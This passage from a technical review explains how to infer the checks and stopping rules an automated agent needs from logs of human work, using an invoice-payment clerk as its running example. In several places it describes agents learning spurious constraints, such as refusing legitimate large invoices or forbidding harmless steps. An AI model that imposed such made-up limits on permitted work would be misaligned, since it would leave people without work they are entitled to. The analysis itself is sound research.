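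For the clerk, the hidden repeats are the most informative. Suppose her log sometimes shows her entering the amount, reopening the order, entering the amount again and paying. She probably went back because she noticed that the amount was wrong. The log has no row for the failed check, but we can infer it from the repeated steps. A hidden bypass is useful too. If she opens the order for some invoices and not others, we can use decision mining to look for the difference between them.

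However, a comparison that passes doesn't alter the sequence, and Wen and colleagues state that no mining algorithm can detect an invisible task that doesn't affect behaviour. For the same reason, the 980 recorded payments can't be used to distinguish a clerk who checks from one who doesn't. Most invisible tasks also aren't checks. In 43 process models from an electricity company in Zhejiang province, about 40% of the nodes only routed cases.

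### Artificial negative events

An event log records what people did, but seldom what they couldn't or wouldn't have done. *Robust Process Discovery with Artificial Negative Events* (Goedertier, Martens and colleagues, 2009) describes a way to guess this missing information. At each position in each sequence, a program considers every activity that didn't happen there. If no other case with the same history continued with that activity, the program adds a *negative event*, which marks the activity as impossible at that point. A second program then learns what has to be true before each activity can happen.

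They illustrate this with applications for a driving licence. One applicant takes car classes and then the practical exam for cars, while another takes motorcycle classes and then the motorcycle exam. Nobody takes car classes and then the motorcycle exam, so the program marks that exam as impossible for the first applicant. The inference is right, but it depends on only two sequences and on the assumption that the log contains everything that can happen. Users can relax the assumption by having the program compare only the last few steps. If it compared only the last one, it would not take into account which classes an applicant had taken.

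The method could recover part of a check from the clerk's log. If she always opens the order before paying, the program will mark "Press Pay" as impossible before "Open order". An agent that learned this rule would at least load the page with the supplier record, though it might not read the numbers.

But if the log contains only paid invoices, it has no example of a clerk sending one to the supervisor, so the program will mark that as impossible too. Adding the stopped invoices removes this false rule but doesn't produce a rule against paying mismatched invoices. The program compares sequences of activities, and a mismatched invoice has the same sequence as any other until the clerk stops. Since 980 invoices with that history went on to "Press Pay", the program won't mark paying as impossible for the other 20. It could do so only if the log recorded the mismatch as an event, which would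 make the check explicit.

Goedertier and colleagues also tried the method on 18,721 customer cases at a European telecom company, where staff could send a case to any of 127 queues. They kept only the 40 busiest queues. Their model correctly allowed 93% of the recorded events but ruled out only 67% of the artificial negative events. An older method scored 96% and 88% on the same measures. Goedertier and colleagues concluded that people's work can be less structured than process-mining programs tend to assume. When work is that loosely structured, a step's absence from the log is weak evidence that the step was forbidden.

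Later researchers have been more cautious with the guesses. *Determining Process Model Precision and Generalization with Weighted Artificial Negative Events*, by vanden Broucke, De Weerdt and colleagues, weights each guess by how certain it is and uses the guesses to score process models. This is safer because a wrong guess lowers a score slightly instead of becoming a rule that an agent follows.

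### Properties that hold before every payment

Decision mining needs stopped cases, but a method from software engineering can work with payments alone. An *invariant* is a property that always holds at a particular point in a program, such as a list being in order whenever a search begins. Programmers rarely write their invariants down. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool that infers them by running the program, recording its variables and testing for 75 kinds of property. Daikon reports the properties that held every time, unless they could easily have held by chance.

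Daikon also accepts spreadsheets, so an analyst could give it a table of everything on record just before each commit action. For the 980 payments, the output might include these properties:

- The amount is above zero.
- The account number on the invoice equals the one in the supplier record.
- The invoice date is no later than today.
- If the amount is above $10,000, the second-signature box isn't empty.

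Each is a candidate check. Daikon can compare two variables, so the log doesn't need a column recording whether the details match. Daikon can also find conditional properties like the last one, which decision mining might miss if every large payment in the log had a second signature.

Many properties hold throughout a log for reasons other than a check. Ernst and colleagues ran Daikon on a small program that stores items in a stack. Daikon reported that no stored item was empty, but only because the test inputs never included an empty one. Similarly, every payment in a log might be below $50,000 because the company had bought nothing that expensive. An agent that treated this as a stopping rule would refuse to pay a legitimate invoice above that amount, such as one for a new lorry.

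De Leoni and colleagues object to using Daikon's output directly as a rule for a branch, since an invariant on one branch may also hold on the other. An amount above zero doesn't explain why the clerk pays an invoice, because the invoices she refuses also have amounts above zero.

For software, a second tool can test Daikon's candidate properties by trying to prove them from the program's code. Ernst and colleagues report that one such tool could prove more than 95% of them for Java programs. A clerk has no code to inspect, so an analyst can only ask her about the candidates, or change one property of an invoice and see what she does.

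Daikon also drops a property after a single exception. If the clerk missed one mismatch in a month, the bank details would match on 980 of her 981 payments, and Daikon would discard the most important property in the table. A better method would look for properties that hold more often than expected, even if not always.

### Coincidence or selection?

How often a property should hold depends on how often it holds when nobody is checking. If 98% of incoming invoices have matching details, and nobody removes the others, the probability that n payments in a row all match is

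0.98ⁿ

Without a check, the probability that all payments match is still 36% after 50 payments, so an unbroken run of 50 is poor evidence of a check. The probability falls below 5% after 149 matching payments in a row, and after 980 it is about 2.5 in a billion. The probability of at most one mismatch among 981 payments is about 5 in 100 million.

The result depends heavily on the incoming rate:

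| Incoming invoices with mismatched details | Probability that 980 in a row match anyway |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5 in a billion |
| 1% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 38% |

The rate therefore has to come from an unfiltered source, such as a sample of invoices taken from the company's inbox before anyone handles them. If the analyst estimates it from paid invoices, she will find no mismatches and conclude there was nothing to catch. A fraud rate published for other companies could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which in the table is the difference between near certainty and no evidence.

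The calculation also treats each payment as a separate draw. If the 980 payments went to only 40 suppliers, and each supplier's details either matched all month or never did, there would be only 40 draws, and the probability that all of them matched would be 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%. An analyst should therefore count suppliers as well as payments.

Testing many properties also makes some accidental matches likely. A table with 40 columns has 780 pairs, and if each pair had a 5% chance of agreeing by accident, about 39 would. The match between bank details is far too improbable to be an accident, but a property supported by only 149 payments could be one.

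A tiny probability rules out coincidence, but a colleague or the payment software may have done the checking instead of the clerk. If the log covers earlier stages, an analyst can see where each property becomes universal. The figures might look like this:

| Property | Arriving at the company | Reaching the clerk | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount is above zero | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice has an order number | 91% | 100% | 100% |
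| Bank details match | 98% | 98% | 100% |

In this example, someone in the post room returns invoices without order numbers, while the bank details match on every invoice only after the clerk's desk and before payment. An agent that replaces the clerk would need to compare the bank details but could rely on the post room for order numbers. If the company later used the same agent to replace the post room too, the agent would need to make both checks. The table still doesn't show whether the clerk or a rule in the payment software checks the bank details, but the company's IT department could probably find out easily.

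### Screen recordings and language models

Business software records only what reaches its database. The clerk could open the supplier record in another window, or copy an account number into a search box, without adding a row to the payment log. *Robotic process mining* looks for routines in more detailed records of clicks, keystrokes and sometimes screenshots. These records contain far more events, and most mean little by themselves.

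Language models can group logged actions into steps that a person can read. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 human attempts at 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. The average recording had 5,831 actions, which they reduced to 981 by merging keystrokes, scrolls and double clicks. Their software then divided each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. Claude Sonnet 3.7 joined neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose and labelled each step with its goal, such as "apply formatting to data sheet".

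The same model also scored the results. In the human recordings, the actions fitted the stated goal in 92.8% of steps, and 83.8% of steps were distinct from their neighbours. The researchers' own ratings agreed substantially with the model's. But these scores don't measure what the summaries left out. If the clerk's four clicks became a step called "pay the invoice", the actions would fit the goal even though the summary omitted the comparison of bank details. The researchers' recorder, like most, also takes screenshots only when someone acts.

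The study did detect checking when it took visible work. People who handed tasks over to AI tools worked 17.7% more slowly, largely because they spent extra time verifying and debugging the results. Opening a file to inspect it, rerunning a program and correcting a figure all leave actions that a model can label. This suggests that screen recordings reveal laborious checks but often miss glances, so a summary may make it look as if the clerk skipped their most practised checks.

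### Pauses and gaze

The timestamps in an event log offer some evidence about glances. On invoice 101, the clerk waited eight seconds between entering the amount and pressing Pay. On invoice 104, she waited 49 seconds and then sent the invoice to her supervisor. Rozinat and van der Aalst suggest that an analyst could add waiting times like these to the table used for decision mining.

For stopping points, this can lead to the causal confusion described earlier. The clerk took 49 seconds because she had found a mismatch, but a decision tree could turn the delay into a rule, such as "if more than 30 seconds have passed, send to supervisor".

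People pause for many reasons besides checking. The page may still be loading, the phone may ring, or the clerk may be distracted. Many logs record only when an activity finished, often to the nearest minute, so the gap between two rows includes any pause plus the time spent on the second activity.

Suppose a clerk who checks invoices waits at least two seconds before clicking Pay on 90% of them, and a clerk who doesn't check waits that long on 30%. One such pause is then three times as likely to come from the clerk who checks. Ten independent pauses in a row would be about 59,000 times as likely, but pauses are seldom independent. If the payment page takes two seconds to load, both clerks will pause every time, and the pauses won't show which one checks, however many are logged.

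Comparing pauses under different conditions is more informative. The clerk might also use the same page for transfers between the company's own accounts, which have no supplier record to compare. If she waits eight seconds on supplier payments and three on internal transfers, loading time can't explain the difference. She must be doing something extra on supplier payments, though she could be rereading the amount rather than checking the supplier record.

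An eye tracker can narrow this down. If the clerk looks from the account number on the invoice to the one in the supplier record and back, she is probably comparing them. This is better evidence than a long look at either number, which she might be copying or resting her eyes on. It is still not proof, because people can look at text without taking it in. A clerk who has seen only matching numbers for months may keep looking from one to the other after she has stopped noticing whether they differ.

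## Inferring constraints from what experts avoid

Suppose the clerk has to open the supplier record in a separate window to read it. She would finish sooner if she skipped this step. If we assume she wants to finish quickly, a likely explanation for the detour is a rule against paying without opening the record.

*Inverse constraint learning* automates this reasoning. It starts with demonstrations and a known goal, written as a *reward*, a score that is higher when the task is done better. It then looks for behaviour that would have scored higher than the expert's, and for a *constraint* that explains why the expert avoided it. A constraint is a rule that forbids certain situations or actions, whatever their reward. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) give the strictest form of the argument in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. If a demonstration is safe and scores as high as the rules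 allow, every higher-scoring way of doing the task must break a rule unknown to the learner.

The strict argument fails if the clerk ever wastes a step. Chou and colleagues allow for some waste by assuming that she takes at most a fixed percentage more steps than the minimum, but this weakens the inference. If paying directly takes two steps and her route takes three, a builder who allows for 50% waste can't conclude anything from the detour.

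### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use probabilities instead. They assume that an expert usually takes high-scoring routes but sometimes takes worse ones. Under a set of constraints C, each permitted trace has a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward R, and a forbidden trace has a probability of zero:

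P(trace | C) = e^R(trace) / Z(C)

Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all permitted traces, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Forbidding a trace that the expert never produced shrinks Z(C), which makes every trace she did produce more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without forbidding any of the demonstrations.

For the clerk, let each step cost one point. Paying directly takes two steps, for a reward of −2, and opening the supplier record first takes three, for a reward of −3:

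| Route | e^R | Probability without a constraint | Probability if she must open the record before paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay directly | 0.135 | 73% | 0% |
| Open the record, then pay | 0.050 | 27% | 100% |

The probability that all 20 demonstrations take the longer route is 0.27²⁰, or about 4 in a trillion, without a constraint, and 1 with it. The evidence stays strong even if the penalty per step is only a tenth of a point. Without a constraint, the longer route should then appear 48% of the time, and the probability of seeing it in all 20 demonstrations would still be about 1 in 3 million.

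Both figures depend on the demonstrations being independent choices. If the clerk opens the record only because somebody taught her to on her first day, the 20 recordings repeat one habit. The method would still report a rule, and it couldn't distinguish a useful check from a step left over from the old software.

It also isn't clear which step of the shortcut is forbidden. Suppose the two steps are typing the amount and pressing Pay. The clerk never does either with the record unopened, so the rule could forbid one or both. Chou and colleagues narrow this down by elimination. Their program marks everything in a demonstration as safe and requires each more efficient route to contain at least one unsafe element. If a colleague types the amount before opening the record and then pays, her demonstration shows that typing first is safe, so the unsafe step must be pressing Pay with the record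 unopened. Small differences between people are therefore useful, though a dataset builder might want to remove them.

Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. They stop when the next constraint would improve the match between predicted and observed traces by less than a set threshold, and the choice of threshold matters a good deal. Suppose the clerk could also open the record a second time before paying, which would make the route four steps long. Once the method has ruled out direct payment, it gives this longest route a probability of 27%. If none of the 20 demonstrations takes it, forbidding it improves the match by 0.31 on Scobee and Sastry's measure, well above their threshold of 0.1. The method would therefore add a rule against looking twice, although a second look just before paying is harmless and sometimes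 valuable.

In their main test, sixteen volunteers walked across a room to a fixed point with an obstacle on the floor in the way. The method divided the floor into one-foot squares and correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also wrongly marked three open squares as blocked. To learn the reward, the researchers had first recorded people crossing the room without the obstacle. An analyst could similarly use the clerk's transfers between the company's own accounts to see how she works when there is no supplier record to open.

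### What the method misses

The result depends on the detour reducing the reward. If the supplier record is already on the order page, as in the original invoice task, the clerk checks it at a glance. Payments with and without that glance produce the same trace and earn the same reward. There is no shortcut for a constraint to rule out, so the method infers no constraint, for the same reason that more recordings didn't help earlier.

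An eye tracker could change this by recording the glance as an action. Even if looking took no effort, a clerk without a rule would look only about half the time, so 20 looks in a row would have a probability of about one in a million. But the model would also infer a rule from any other habitual eye movement.

A constraint is hard to infer from demonstrations if it forbids something people were unlikely to do anyway. In a test on an artificial grid, Scobee and Sastry forbade several moves, including a diagonal one that led away from the goal. Their method never identified that constraint, because nobody would have made the move even if it had been allowed. Similarly, demonstrations by an office worker trying to finish quickly would give little evidence of rules against strange actions, such as paying an invoice twice.

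Even when the method works, it may recover only half of the check. The 20 demonstrations support a rule that the clerk must open the record before paying, but not that she must stop if the details differ, because the details matched every time. An agent that followed the inferred rule would open the record for a fraudulent invoice and then pay it.

Recorded stops would supply the other half, since a stop also passes up a reward. Suppose a completed payment is worth five points, and sending an invoice to the supervisor takes as many steps as paying it. A clerk without a rule would then refuse only 0.7% of invoices, so a single stop favours some rule over none by about 150 to 1. The method can find the right rule only if someone has put "Pay while the details differ" on its list of candidates. Scobee and Sastry also require every demonstration to obey a constraint, so one mismatched invoice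 paid by mistake would remove the right rule from consideration.

The most serious assumption is that the builder knows the goal. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so researchers usually fix the reward and infer only the constraint. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticises this separation as unrealistic, because human feedback often reflects an unknown mixture of aims. If the clerk holds invoices until Friday to keep cash in the bank, but the builder has assumed that she wants to pay as early as possible, the method will infer that she isn't allowed to pay from Monday to Thursday.

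### Learning from several tasks

An expert doing one task has no reason to enter most of the situations she is allowed to enter. A learner can easily mistake these for forbidden ones. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives an example with two experts crossing a grid, one preferring grass and the other rock. Neither steps on water, and the algorithm correctly marks the water as forbidden. It also wrongly marks several ordinary tiles that neither expert visited.

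Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, reduce this problem by learning one constraint from many tasks. Their method alternates between two steps. The learner finds the best-scoring policy that the current constraint allows for each task. The program then chooses a new constraint c that penalises the learner's behaviour as much as possible relative to the expert's:

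maximise Σ [J(learner, c) − J(expert, c)], summed over tasks

J is the expected total penalty in a run. On the invoices, the learner would start by paying directly. The program would penalise paying without opening the record, so the learner would start opening it and the difference would disappear. If the data also included refunds and staff expenses, they would show that the clerk is allowed to press buttons she never needs for an invoice. A rule that held for all three kinds of work would be more credible than one based on invoices alone.

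Kim and colleagues had a simulated four-legged robot infer the walls of a maze from demonstrations. Data from one task produced false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and then combining them didn't work either. Training one constraint on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze. The experts were programs trained with the true walls, so they obeyed the constraint far more consistently than most people would.

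Variety helps, but identifying a constraint completely would take a great deal of it. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many distinct expert policies, each limited by the constraint, as there are combinations of situation and action. A payment system with 50 screens and ten actions on each would need 500. They consider full recovery unrealistic and instead guarantee that the learner will be about as safe as the expert on average, across tasks like those in the data. The learner could still do badly on a rare task.

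### Soft and probabilistic constraints

The constraints so far are *hard*, meaning that they apply to every run. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, learn *soft* constraints, which have to hold only on average:

E[total cost of a run] ≤ β

Here β is an allowance. Their example is an agent that may use an average of three units of energy per run, so it can use four on one run if it uses two on another. An allowance makes sense for energy and lets a method learn from an expert who occasionally breaks the rule, but it is a poor fit for commit actions. If the clerk's constraint allowed mismatched payments on up to 2% of invoices, an agent could pay all 1,000 and stay within its allowance.

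On four small simulated tasks, Gaurav and colleagues recovered the true constraint more accurately than an earlier method, with mean squared errors of 0.02 to 0.08 compared with 0.11 to 0.27. They also built tests from drone recordings of German motorway traffic, in which the method learned how speed and the gap to the car in front limited what drivers did.

A *probabilistic* constraint expresses how sure the learner is that an action is allowed. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022), the learner gives each action in each situation a range of plausible values between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A wide range means the learner has little evidence. This would help a payment agent, which could ask a person about actions with wide ranges and refuse outright only those it was confident were forbidden.

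The benchmark compares this method with three others on five simulated robots and two motorway tasks. The figures are the share of 100 test runs in which the trained agent broke the true constraint:

| Task | Reward penalty | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
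| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

The maximum-entropy method descends from Scobee and Sastry's. No method did best throughout. The reward-penalty method broke the motorway rules least often but drove badly, scoring −17.0 on the distance task compared with 4.6 for the probabilistic method. Violation rates like these would be unacceptable for an agent that sends payments, although the robots face much harder control problems than a clerk does.

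To test the effect of mistakes in the demonstrations, the benchmark's researchers added random actions to the half-cheetah data until 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert runs broke the constraint. The agents broke it more often as that share rose. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, but its performance also fell sharply at 80%.

The motorway tasks are less realistic than they look. The surrounding traffic comes from recordings of real drivers, but the expert is a program trained to obey a speed limit of 40 metres per second or keep a minimum gap of 20 metres. The researchers used a program because nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers follow, so there would have been no correct answer to score against. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it favours the methods, because a program trained to maximise a known reward under a known constraint fits their assumptions almost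 perfectly. A clerk fits them less well, because clerks have habits, get tired and care about things that nobody wrote into the reward.

More recent work needs less data about unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, first train a model to predict what each action leads to. They then randomly change short stretches of an expert's demonstration and use the model to predict the results. If a changed version would score higher than the original, the method treats it as probably forbidden, since otherwise the expert would have done it. For the clerk, the method would remove the step that opens the supplier record, predict that the shorter version scores one point higher, and mark the shorter version as suspect, without anyone having to send a bad payment.

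In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for the best earlier method, which also had access to runs that might have broken the rules. A planner using the learned constraints still spent 4% to 9% of its time in unsafe places. The method also still needs a known reward, and the quality of its imagined shortcuts depends on how well it predicts what the software would do.

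### The point of no return

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learner generally recovers a larger constraint than the rule in the expert's mind, such as "don't hit the tree". Most of this research assumes that it recovers the rule itself. The rule covers the *failure set*, the situations in which the failure has already happened. The larger constraint is the *backward reachable tube*, which also includes every situation from which failure is now unavoidable, such as a car travelling at high speed one metre from a tree.

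A driver who never hits the tree never enters the tube either, because she couldn't get out of it in time. And anyone who stays out of the tube misses the tree, because the tree is inside it. The two rules therefore permit exactly the same successful drives, and safe demonstrations can't tell them apart. Qadri and colleagues then show which of the two a learner ends up with. An ideal classifier, trained to separate the expert's situations from those of a learner without constraints, gives each situation s the score

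c(s) = log(learner's visits to s ÷ expert's visits to s)

The unconstrained learner goes everywhere at least occasionally, but the expert never enters the tube, so the score there is infinite and the classifier marks the whole tube as forbidden. The proof assumes that the expert visits every safe situation, because any she never visits would also get an infinite score. This is another reason to collect varied tasks.

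They checked the result with a simulated car and a round obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations from trained programs. One version of the car could change speed and direction quickly, while the other was sluggish. The learned constraint resembled the computed tube in both cases and was larger for the sluggish car, which has to start turning earlier.

This is useful for stopping rules because an agent needs to stop while stopping still helps, and the edge of the tube marks the last moment when it does. With a fraudulent invoice, the failure is the money arriving in the fraudster's account, so a rule that recognised only that failure would stop the agent too late.

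The moment when failure becomes unavoidable depends on what the person can do. Suppose the company's bank sends payments at five o'clock, and the clerk can cancel them until then. She sometimes presses Pay first and compares the bank details in the afternoon. Failure becomes unavoidable for her only at five, so a constraint learned from her would allow a mismatched payment to sit in the queue. For an agent without permission to cancel, failure becomes unavoidable when it presses Pay. An agent that planned ahead with an accurate model of its own permissions could work out that it had to check before pressing Pay, but one that only avoided the situations marked as forbidden would notice the problem too late.

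A constraint learned from a less capable demonstrator can make a more capable agent too cautious. Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint learned from a sluggish car keeps an agile one away from places where it could easily have turned. A learner might also mistake the limits of the demonstrator's tools for rules. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes skilled operators whose controls force them to move a robot arm slowly and in separate stages, although the arm could move smoothly. Similarly, an office clerk may pay invoices one at a time because her software licence doesn't include bulk payments, and an agent could wrongly infer a rule against them.

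Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different abilities, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only what all the constraints forbid. They haven't yet tested this. For invoices, it would mean recording clerks with different permissions, which a large accounts department could probably arrange.

### Learning when to end a task

A constraint says what an agent must not do, but it doesn't say when to end the work. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, the usual way to represent endings is the *options framework*, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An *option* is a reusable piece of behaviour, such as "pay this invoice", with three parts:

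- an initiation set, the situations in which the agent may start it
- a policy, which chooses actions while it runs
- a termination condition β(s), the probability of ending in situation s (unrelated to the allowance β above)

The initiation set can include checks to make before starting, such as whether the company has already paid the invoice. The termination condition can include the check that the work is done and any reason to stop early.

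An agent can learn β from rewards. In the *option-critic* method, which Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup published in 2017, training raises the probability of ending an option wherever continuing is worth less than choosing again among all the options. The agent would learn to stop on a mismatched invoice if paying it led to a large penalty, but someone would have to identify the bad payments and assign that penalty.

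An agent can also learn β from demonstrations, by treating the last situation in each one as an example of ending and all earlier ones as examples of carrying on. Training then maximises

Σ log β(last situation) + Σ log(1 − β(earlier situation))

The clerk's 980 recorded payments provide 980 examples of ending, all with the payment on the outgoing list, and 3,920 examples of carrying on, four per payment, one before each visible step. The agent learns what a finished payment looks like but has no example of an abandoned one. All 980 examples of the screen just before Pay show the clerk carrying on, so training pushes β towards zero at the clerk's stopping point.

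Adding the 20 stopped invoices gives the agent examples of ending before Pay. If it can see both sets of bank details, it can learn to end when they differ. But β gives only the probability that the option ends, not the reason, so a completed payment and a refused one would both count as endings. If the rest of the system treated every ended option as finished, it would mark all 20 refused invoices as paid. The demonstrations therefore need separate labels for finished, abandoned and handed over. Someone has to add these labels, because the clicks stop in all three cases.

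## Showing experts faulty cases and letting them take over

A builder whose recordings contain too few stops can create more examples. The builder can let a partly trained agent do the work while the clerk watches and corrects it, or slip faulty invoices into the clerk's usual work and record what she does with them.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the standard method for learning from corrections. They call it *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation":

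1. The expert performs the task, and a program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task and often reaches situations that the expert never would.
3. The expert says what she would have done in each of those situations.
4. The program adds her answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the builder keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

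In the early rounds, the expert may also take some of the actions so that a bad learner doesn't spend all its time in hopeless situations.

Ross and colleagues tried this with DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. A cloned policy kept falling off no matter how many laps the expert drove, because the laps were similar and included no recoveries from mistakes. The policy trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings contained no examples of getting past one from close up.

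They also proved a better bound than the eT² that applies to cloning. The extra cost with DAgger is roughly

u × e × T

Here T is again the number of steps, and e is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches. Like the recoverability parameter described earlier, u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert then takes over. If that action is a payment to a fraudster, u is the whole amount, so the bound guarantees little.

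To use DAgger on the invoice task, the builder could have an agent work through copies of real invoices and ask the clerk what she would do at each screen. When the bank details differ, she would answer "stop" at the screen before Pay, which provides the example her recorded payments lack. However, mismatches come from the invoices, not from the agent's mistakes, and a batch of 50 ordinary invoices has a 36% chance of containing none. The StepFun researchers' training on agents' own mistakes has the same limitation.

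### Who decides when to hand over

In DAgger, the expert labels actions without having full control. This is awkward for a driver, because the car responds to the wheel only some of the time or not at all. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this lowers the quality of the labels and can make the car unstable. In their version, the learner drives until the expert judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. She then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. The learner trains only on what she does while in control.

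Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles. In simulation, its policy collided and left the road less often than policies trained by DAgger or behavioral cloning on a similar number of labels. DAgger also became unstable in later rounds. They suspect this happened because the learner was in control more of the time and the driver's labels got worse.

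Letting the expert take over works only if she can react in time, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where she can't. A car drifting towards the edge of a road gives some warning, but an agent can press Pay a fraction of a second after typing the amount. A payment agent would therefore have to pause before each commit action and show the clerk what it was about to do.

The learner can also ask for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) describes a learner that can make only a limited number of requests and saves them for situations that seem unfamiliar or risky. Kelly and colleagues measure something similar, which they call *doubt*, by training several networks on the same data and comparing how much their chosen actions differ. They record the doubt each time the expert takes over and average the last quarter of these values to get a threshold above which the policy is probably unsafe.

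Neither signal is likely to help with a missing check. Networks trained on 980 successful payments would all press Pay on a mismatched invoice, because the screen looks almost the same as those in training. Their measured uncertainty would therefore be low. An estimate of risk could do better, but only after someone had labelled the bad payments. An agent that doesn't compare bank details has nothing to trigger a question about them, so the clerk has to interrupt.

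### What a takeover reveals about the moments before it

Kelly and colleagues discard everything that happens while the learner is in control, but Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) use it in *Expert Intervention Learning*. They assume that the expert leaves the learner alone as long as it is doing well enough, even if she would have acted differently, and takes over as soon as it isn't. They can then treat the learner's actions just before a takeover as bad and its other actions as good enough.

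The learner gives each action a in situation s a score Q(s, a), where a higher score is worse, and always picks the action with the lowest score. Training tries to satisfy three constraints, where B is a fixed limit:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for actions that the expert let pass
- Q(s, a) > B for actions shortly before a takeover
- Q(s, expert's action) < Q(s, any other action) during a takeover

The first two constraints teach the learner to avoid situations where the expert has to take over, and the third teaches it how to recover from them. Spencer and colleagues show the difference with a small example in which going left always leads to a takeover and going right never does. A learner that trains only on takeovers can copy the expert's recovery perfectly and still go left every time. An invoice agent with the same fault would correctly send mismatched invoices to the supervisor after the clerk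 stopped it, but it would always need the clerk to stop it first.

They tested the method on a model car a tenth of normal size, which had to learn a sharp right turn without hitting the walls:

| Method | Expert samples | Total samples | Jerkiness of final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | over 1,680 (never succeeded) | over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

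HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with fewer samples, but it wove from side to side because its takeover data was mostly sharp corrections. In simulation, Expert Intervention Learning needed the fewest samples of any method. So learning from the times when the expert did not take over clearly improved the driving, though it did not always make learning faster.

The method depends on knowing which actions the expert objected to. Spencer and colleagues mark the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad, which covers about three metres of driving. An invoice task would need a short window, so a slow reaction could lead the program to mark the wrong action. Suppose the program marks only the agent's last action as bad. If the clerk notices a mismatch a second after the agent presses Pay, the agent may already have opened the next invoice. The program would then mark opening that invoice as bad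 and the payment as good enough.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the movement the robot had planned but not yet made when the person took over, and pairing it with what the person did instead from the same position. If an invoice agent announced "press Pay" and the clerk instead sent the invoice to her supervisor, the pair would show exactly which action she rejected, and no bad payment would be made.

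### When people step in

An expert's excessive trust is harder to fix than her slow reactions. If the clerk starts reading her email after watching 200 correct payments, Expert Intervention Learning will count her silence as approval. If she catches 14 of 20 mismatches, the data will contain 14 takeovers and six mismatched payments labelled good enough. HG-DAgger would lose those six examples but wouldn't learn anything false from them.

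Spencer and colleagues varied how readily a simulated expert took over. An expert that took over readily used up a lot of expert time and kept the learner from making instructive mistakes, while one that was slow to take over gave the learner too little to learn from. The best results came from an expert between the two. In another driving game, where the expert judged similar situations inconsistently, the learner improved quickly and then stopped improving.

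A program could instead estimate how much a person's silence means. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build a model of when people intervene and learn from both the takeovers and the moments without one. For the clerk, suppose 2% of invoices are mismatched, she catches 70% of those and never interrupts a good payment. The probability that an invoice she let through is mismatched is then

(0.02 × 0.3) ÷ (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98) = 0.6%

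Her silence is evidence that the payment was fine, but it leaves about six mismatches in every 1,000 payments.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied when people intervene. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, in 24 runs. They stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress over a longer stretch, whereas many methods assume that a person reacts to a bad action. The robot's actions at moments of takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. People's corrections were often poor, so the method uses them as hints about what to try rather than as actions to copy. It achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods.

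A study of eight people and a robot arm is weak evidence about office work, but its finding is worrying if we rely on supervisors to catch missed stopping points. A stuck robot is easy to notice, but an agent that doesn't check the bank details just reaches the Pay button sooner. If supervisors mainly watch for a lack of progress, they will help an agent that can't find a menu but let a fraudulent payment through.

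People's corrections also vary, and this variation can be useful. *BEE* (2026) describes a robot that learns which aspects of a correction people make consistently and follows only those aspects closely. It averaged 91.2% on three real-world tasks, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. For example, clerks who find a mismatch might all refuse to pay but differ over whether to email or phone the supervisor. An agent should treat the refusal as fixed and the means of contact as open.

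### Takeovers with a reason

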